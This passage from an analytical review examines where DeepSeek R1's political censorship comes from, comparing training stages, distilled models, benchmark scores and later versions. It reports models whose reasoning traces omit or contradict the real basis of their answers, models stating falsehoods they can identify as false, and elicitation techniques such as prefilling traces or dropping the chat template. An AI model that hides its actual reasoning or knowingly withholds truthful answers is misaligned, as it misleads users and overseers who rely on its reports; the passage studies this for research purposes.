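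R1 also leaves some things out of its answers on ordinary subjects. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models exam questions with hints about the expected answer and checked whether they mentioned the hints. It reports a "suppression rate" of 23.7 per cent for R1, which measures how often its answer left out a hint that its trace had acknowledged, and classes R1 among the more transparent models. Marjanović and Patel likewise found that R1's answer does not always result from its reasoning. Evidence of political censorship therefore has to show that R1 leaves out more on sensitive subjects than on comparable ordinary ones.

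Qiu and colleagues' second method has a more basic problem, which is that it uses a different model to estimate what R1 would have answered without suppression. They gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 as a new prompt and called V3's output the "expected" response. According to DeepSeek's API guide, R1 produces both the trace and the answer itself, but Qiu and colleagues believed that it passes its trace to a base model that writes the answer. A difference between the expected and actual responses may therefore reflect differences in how two separately trained models write. V3 could also have left out the same sensitive material as R1, which would hide real suppression.

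The words that appeared in V3's responses but not in R1's add to this doubt. Among the most frequent were the Chinese words for "review" or "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "core", and, for specific events, "suggestion" and "improve". The team concludes that R1 avoids evaluation and analysis. But a model might also use these words to assess writing. V3 received only the trace, so it may sometimes have reviewed the trace instead of answering the original question. "Transparency", which was missing from R1's answers on 52 of the 286 specific events, fits the censorship interpretation better, but the same doubt applies.

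The evidence for propaganda is weaker. On broad themes, R1 used "innovation", "enhance", "influence" and "face" (as in facing a problem) more often than V3 did. Qiu and colleagues note that these words are among the 500 most common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. They are also ordinary words in Chinese writing about policy or business. On specific events, R1 used "influence" less often than V3 did.

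One result suggests that R1's reasoning is not always candid. About a quarter of the historical topics showed signs of censorship, yet V3's responses to those traces were consistently similar to R1's answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1 may have moved away from the question while still reasoning. If so, its answers followed reasoning that was already slanted, as in the traces about Taiwan.

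Every trace in the study's 634 replies contained at least one keyword, so none was empty. This is surprising because Naseh and colleagues often saw empty traces in full R1. They also found a higher censorship rate, probably in large part because their prompts were chosen because R1 censored them. Qiu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to stricter distilled models, but it came from full R1.

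DeepSeek's API may also have started each trace with the line break that the company recommends to keep R1 from skipping its reasoning. R1 would then have had to reason about questions for which it would otherwise have left the trace empty, but it could still have given the evasive answer it had learned. In that case, R1 would give the same censored answer after an empty trace on one host and after a trace that contradicts it on another.

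## Which stage of training the traces point to

Patterns in the traces alone can't identify the stage of training behind the censorship, because the same censored answer can follow an empty trace on one host and a full trace on another. Comparing models that had different training is more useful. The distilled R1 models went through SFT on DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 samples but not safety RL. Full R1 went through both, and R1-Zero went through neither.

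### One Llama model before and after distillation

DeepSeek made the distilled Llama 70B by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on those samples in two or three passes. Rager and colleagues compared the original and the distilled model using an automated search for forbidden topics. The search makes a model complete a list of such topics, then starts another list from each one. Because a model might list a topic it is willing to discuss, the researchers also had it write and answer six requests about each topic. They counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them.

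The distilled model refused questions on topics including Taiwan, human rights, protests, China's political system and the COVID-19 pandemic, while Llama-3.3-70B answered questions on all of these. The two models behaved much more alike when asked about illegal activities.

The SFT samples were therefore enough to install the political refusals. The empty traces must come from the samples too, because Meta had not trained Llama-3.3 to reason between think tags. The wording of the refusals also suggests that they come from the samples, because full R1, the distilled Qwen-7B and the distilled Llama 70B use the same canned refusal despite having three different base models. They share the set of samples, which DeepSeek used to train full R1 before safety RL began.

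This is the best evidence that SFT put at least some of the censorship into R1, but it doesn't show where the censored samples came from. V3 supplied part of the SFT data and had itself been through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so R1 could have learned to imitate refusals that V3 learned through reinforcement learning. Rager and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their search whether the censorship was trained deliberately or came from unintended generalisation.

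It is also unclear how many censored samples DeepSeek would have needed. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, 30 censored responses about Taiwan were enough to make a Qwen model censor nearly all Taiwan questions, but those 30 made up about 3 per cent of its training examples. The same share of DeepSeek's 804,745 samples would be more than 23,000. It is not known whether the number or the share matters more.

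### Safety RL and Chinese SimpleQA

The main evidence that the censorship came from safety RL is a remark by DeepSeek. R1 scores lower than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of obscure factual knowledge, and in the first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek attributes this to R1 refusing certain questions after safety RL. The paper doesn't say that the questions were political.

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the percentage of correct answers after each stage of training. The English SimpleQA is a useful comparison.

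| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | English SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 68.0 | 24.9 |
| R1-Zero | 66.4 | 30.3 |
| R1 after the first SFT | 58.8 | 17.8 |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 28.2 |
| R1 after the second SFT | 66.9 | 24.9 |
| Final R1 | 63.7 | 30.1 |

In the last stage, the English score rose by 5.2 percentage points while the Chinese score fell by 3.2. A general loss of knowledge probably wouldn't cause the scores to move in opposite directions, so the results lend some support to DeepSeek's explanation. But the scores count only correct answers, so a refusal lowers them just as a mistake does. The last stage also included training on reasoning and helpfulness, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from the harmlessness grader.

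The Chinese score on this test was higher after the second round of SFT, the stage the Llama comparison points to, than before it. This is only weak evidence against SFT as a source of political censorship, because a test of general knowledge may contain very few questions that R1 would censor. For the same reason, the later drop in the score is only weak evidence of political censorship.

### How SFT and safety RL could combine

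The two explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model already produces, so SFT may have taught R1 to refuse, and safety RL may then have made it refuse more often.

Suppose that after SFT, R1 refused a particular question about Taiwan 5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question in the first round of reinforcement learning and kept most of its settings for the second. The chance that at least one of 16 outputs is a refusal would be

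1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

Now suppose that exactly one output is a refusal, and that the harmlessness grader gives it a reward of 1 and the other fifteen a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.242, so the refusal's advantage is

(1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ 3.9

while each of the other outputs has an advantage of about −0.26. The update would strongly favour the refusal, and over many such questions a rare habit could become the usual response. If SFT had never taught R1 to refuse the question, all 16 outputs would probably be answers and there would be no refusal to reward.

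These rewards are hypothetical, since DeepSeek hasn't published the guidelines behind the grader's labels. If the guidelines covered Chinese politics, safety RL could also have made empty traces more common, because an empty trace contains nothing for the grader to penalise.

The refusals that CrowdStrike recorded fit this account less well. A grader that penalised help for Falun Gong should have penalised the detailed plans in the traces as well as any code in the answers. It seems more likely that R1 learned from examples to refuse once it starts its final answer. But safety RL may have been too weak to remove such plans from the traces, as R1's results on HarmBench suggest.

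The traces that cite rules are harder to link to a stage of training. V3 wrote some of the reasoning in the SFT samples, following instructions to begin with the user's situation and unstated needs. It could have added remarks about compliance when the subject was political, and R1 could have learned to imitate them. None of DeepSeek's published samples contains such a remark, so this is a guess.

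### V3, R1-Zero and the role of pretraining

V3 censors less than R1. When Naseh and colleagues gave V3 their 10,030 prompts through Microsoft's Azure service, it answered 1,296 with a stock statement and refused 48, or 13.4 per cent in total. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored. But R1 also censored the great majority of questions in their separate test of 96 subjects, which were not chosen that way.

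A fairer comparison comes from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that put 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to several models and used another model to grade the replies. According to the China Media Project's analysis of the data, V3 fully answered 52 per cent of the questions in Chinese, and the original R1 answered 30 per cent. R1's own training therefore seems to have added censorship to any it inherited from V3. Either R1's SFT or its safety RL could be responsible, since both came after the two models diverged.

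R1-Zero, which had neither, would be a better test. If it discussed Tiananmen openly, pretraining alone could not explain the censorship. If it recited official positions, some of R1's stock phrases probably came from the Chinese web pages in the pretraining data. None of these studies gave R1-Zero the same prompts.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They tested ways of getting truthful answers from censored Chinese models, mainly two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. One of the most effective methods was to drop the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns, and have the model continue a plain document. The most effective methods also worked on R1-0528, the May 2025 update.

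If pretraining had left these models with only the official account, a change of format could not have brought out the facts. The result suggests that the models learned the facts in pretraining and later learned to withhold them when answering as an assistant. However, the plain document also described a censored Chinese AI and then introduced an "Unbiased AI", so the model had a strong cue to be frank as well as a new format. The result also concerns post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show whether SFT or safety RL taught the models to withhold the facts.

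### Why full and distilled models gave conflicting results

The comparison between full and distilled models relies on tests that gave conflicting results about which models leave their traces empty.

A further experiment by Naseh and colleagues explains much of this. They gave full R1 the 10,030 prompts again, but began its trace with the words "Okay, the user is asking", and repeated them if R1 still didn't reason. For 97.86 per cent of the prompts, R1 now reasoned and gave an answer that the researchers counted as uncensored. It refused 13 of the remaining 215 without reasoning, and reasoned about the other 202 before refusing or giving a stock statement.

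| Test | Model | How the trace began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberey and Evans | Distilled Qwen, three sizes | Opening think tag only | Empty traces on 60 to 75% of sensitive prompts |
| Naseh and colleagues | All six distilled models | Unclear | 0.15 to 0.30% censored |
| Naseh and colleagues | Full R1 | Unclear | 10,030 prompts censored with empty traces, by selection |
| Naseh and colleagues | Full R1 | Tag and an opening phrase | 2.14% of the same prompts censored |
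| Qiu and colleagues | Full R1 on DeepSeek's API | Unclear | A trace in all 634 replies |

So when someone else starts its trace, full R1 behaves much more like the distilled models in Naseh and colleagues' test. This makes it more likely that the distilled models produced so few empty traces because the software had supplied the line break that DeepSeek recommends. Naseh and colleagues give an example that supports this explanation. When asked how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "virtual citizen credits", a distilled model briefly introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its trace, then refused in its answer. The introduction reads like a stock reply unrelated to the question, as one might expect from a model that had to write something in a block it would otherwise have left empty.

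Differences between the prompts may also matter, but they can't explain the change in full R1, because Naseh and colleagues used the same prompts both times.

There may still be a real difference between the full and distilled models. Casademunt and colleagues left the distilled Llama 70B out of their tests because it stated falsehoods significantly less often than R1. They suggest that distillation may have had less effect because the original Llama model was uncensored. The lower rate is also consistent with safety RL having strengthened the censorship in full R1 alone, but the two models differ in size and pretraining too. The distilled models can therefore show that SFT was enough to produce the behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how much of full R1's censorship came from SFT.

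### Whether a trace states the cause of an answer

Writing the start of R1's trace for it changes its answer, so the empty trace is partly a cause of the censorship and not only a symptom. Rager and colleagues found that adding a trace usually prevented censorship on political questions, but removing the trace rarely caused a refusal on harmless ones.

A trace may not give the reasons for the model's answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined 12 models' answers to exam questions that each included a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key. The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 10,506 cases, and in 1,284 of these (12.2 per cent) the trace contained none of the keywords for the hint. In some of those 1,284 cases, the model may have made the same mistake without the hint, or the trace may have paraphrased the hint. Still, a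 trace that never mentions political rules doesn't prove that such rules, or training based on them, had no influence.

R1 can also justify an answer with reasoning that is absent from its trace. In one case, its trace for a question about diabetic patients included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported the correct answer. R1 then gave the hinted answer instead and justified it with an explanation about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. It can presumably also make up reasons for political answers that it reached in some other way.

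Gaps between traces and answers are not peculiar to Chinese models either. The study's suppression rates vary widely in both China and the United States:

| Model | Developer's country | Hint in the trace only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | China | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 93.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | United States | 88.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | United States | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 23.7 |
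| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 19.6 |

The high figures don't necessarily indicate concealment. GPT-OSS-120B often answered with a single letter, which leaves no room to mention a hint. R1 usually explained its answers, and that alone would lower its figure. But the figures vary among models from the same country, so a difference between R1's trace and its answer is not in itself a sign of Chinese censorship.

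The study hypothesizes that rewards based only on the final answer may cause these gaps, because they do not encourage a model to keep its answer consistent with its trace. R1 fits this hypothesis poorly, since DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers throughout its reinforcement learning, yet it has one of the lowest rates of such gaps.

A better test of whether a rule in a trace causes R1's answer would be to delete the rule and let R1 continue from the edited text. If R1 still gave the official line, the rule was probably a by-product of the same training that produced the answer. Researchers could try this on the traces about Taiwan and Xinjiang that mention compliance.

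The effect of reasoning may also be specific to R1. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning reasoning on or off made no significant difference to how honest their Qwen3 models were. The models stated falsehoods even with reasoning on, yet when asked to judge their own responses, they identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

### Censorship after retraining and in later models

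The American company Perplexity AI tried to remove R1's censorship by training it further on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1 1776. Rager and colleagues examined a 70B version at two levels of numerical precision. The model answered questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics with 16-bit weights, but refused all ten with 8-bit weights. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit model left its trace empty and gave the familiar refusal.

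Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run by rounding its weights, which may have cancelled some of Perplexity's changes. For example, if retraining moved a weight from 0.0200 to 0.0203 and the 8-bit format stored values in steps of 0.001, both numbers would round to 0.020 and the change would be lost. Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The result suggests that Perplexity had masked the censorship without fully removing it. It also lends a little support to the SFT account, because the refusals that returned had the same form as those the distilled models had learned from DeepSeek's samples. Perplexity's own service had been running the quantised model, and the company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues later reported no censorship when they ran their 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's API. They may have run them after the fix or used the full-size model.

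DeepSeek itself moved in the other direction. In SpeechMap's test, R1-0528 fully answered only one question out of 50 in Chinese. The China Media Project found that the original R1 often discussed a sensitive question at length while steering the reader towards the official view, whereas R1-0528 tended to recite party slogans. Asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, R1-0528 replied that China does not comment on the internal affairs of the United States. It answered the same question in detail in English. In SpeechMap's test, its English answers were slightly more open than the original R1's.

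A change this large within four months, and mainly in one language, is hard to attribute to pretraining. DeepSeek more likely changed its post-training data or rewards, but the answers aren't enough to determine which. The China Media Project links the change to the government's growing interest in DeepSeek after January 2025. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that the government instructed DeepSeek to make the change. The China Media Project analyzed only answers, so its analysis can't show whether the slogans followed empty traces.

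The evidence on a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, concerns exam hints, not politics. Its suppression rate was 92.5 per cent, far above R1's. If it treats political material the same way, its answers will be much less reliable evidence than R1's of what its traces contain.
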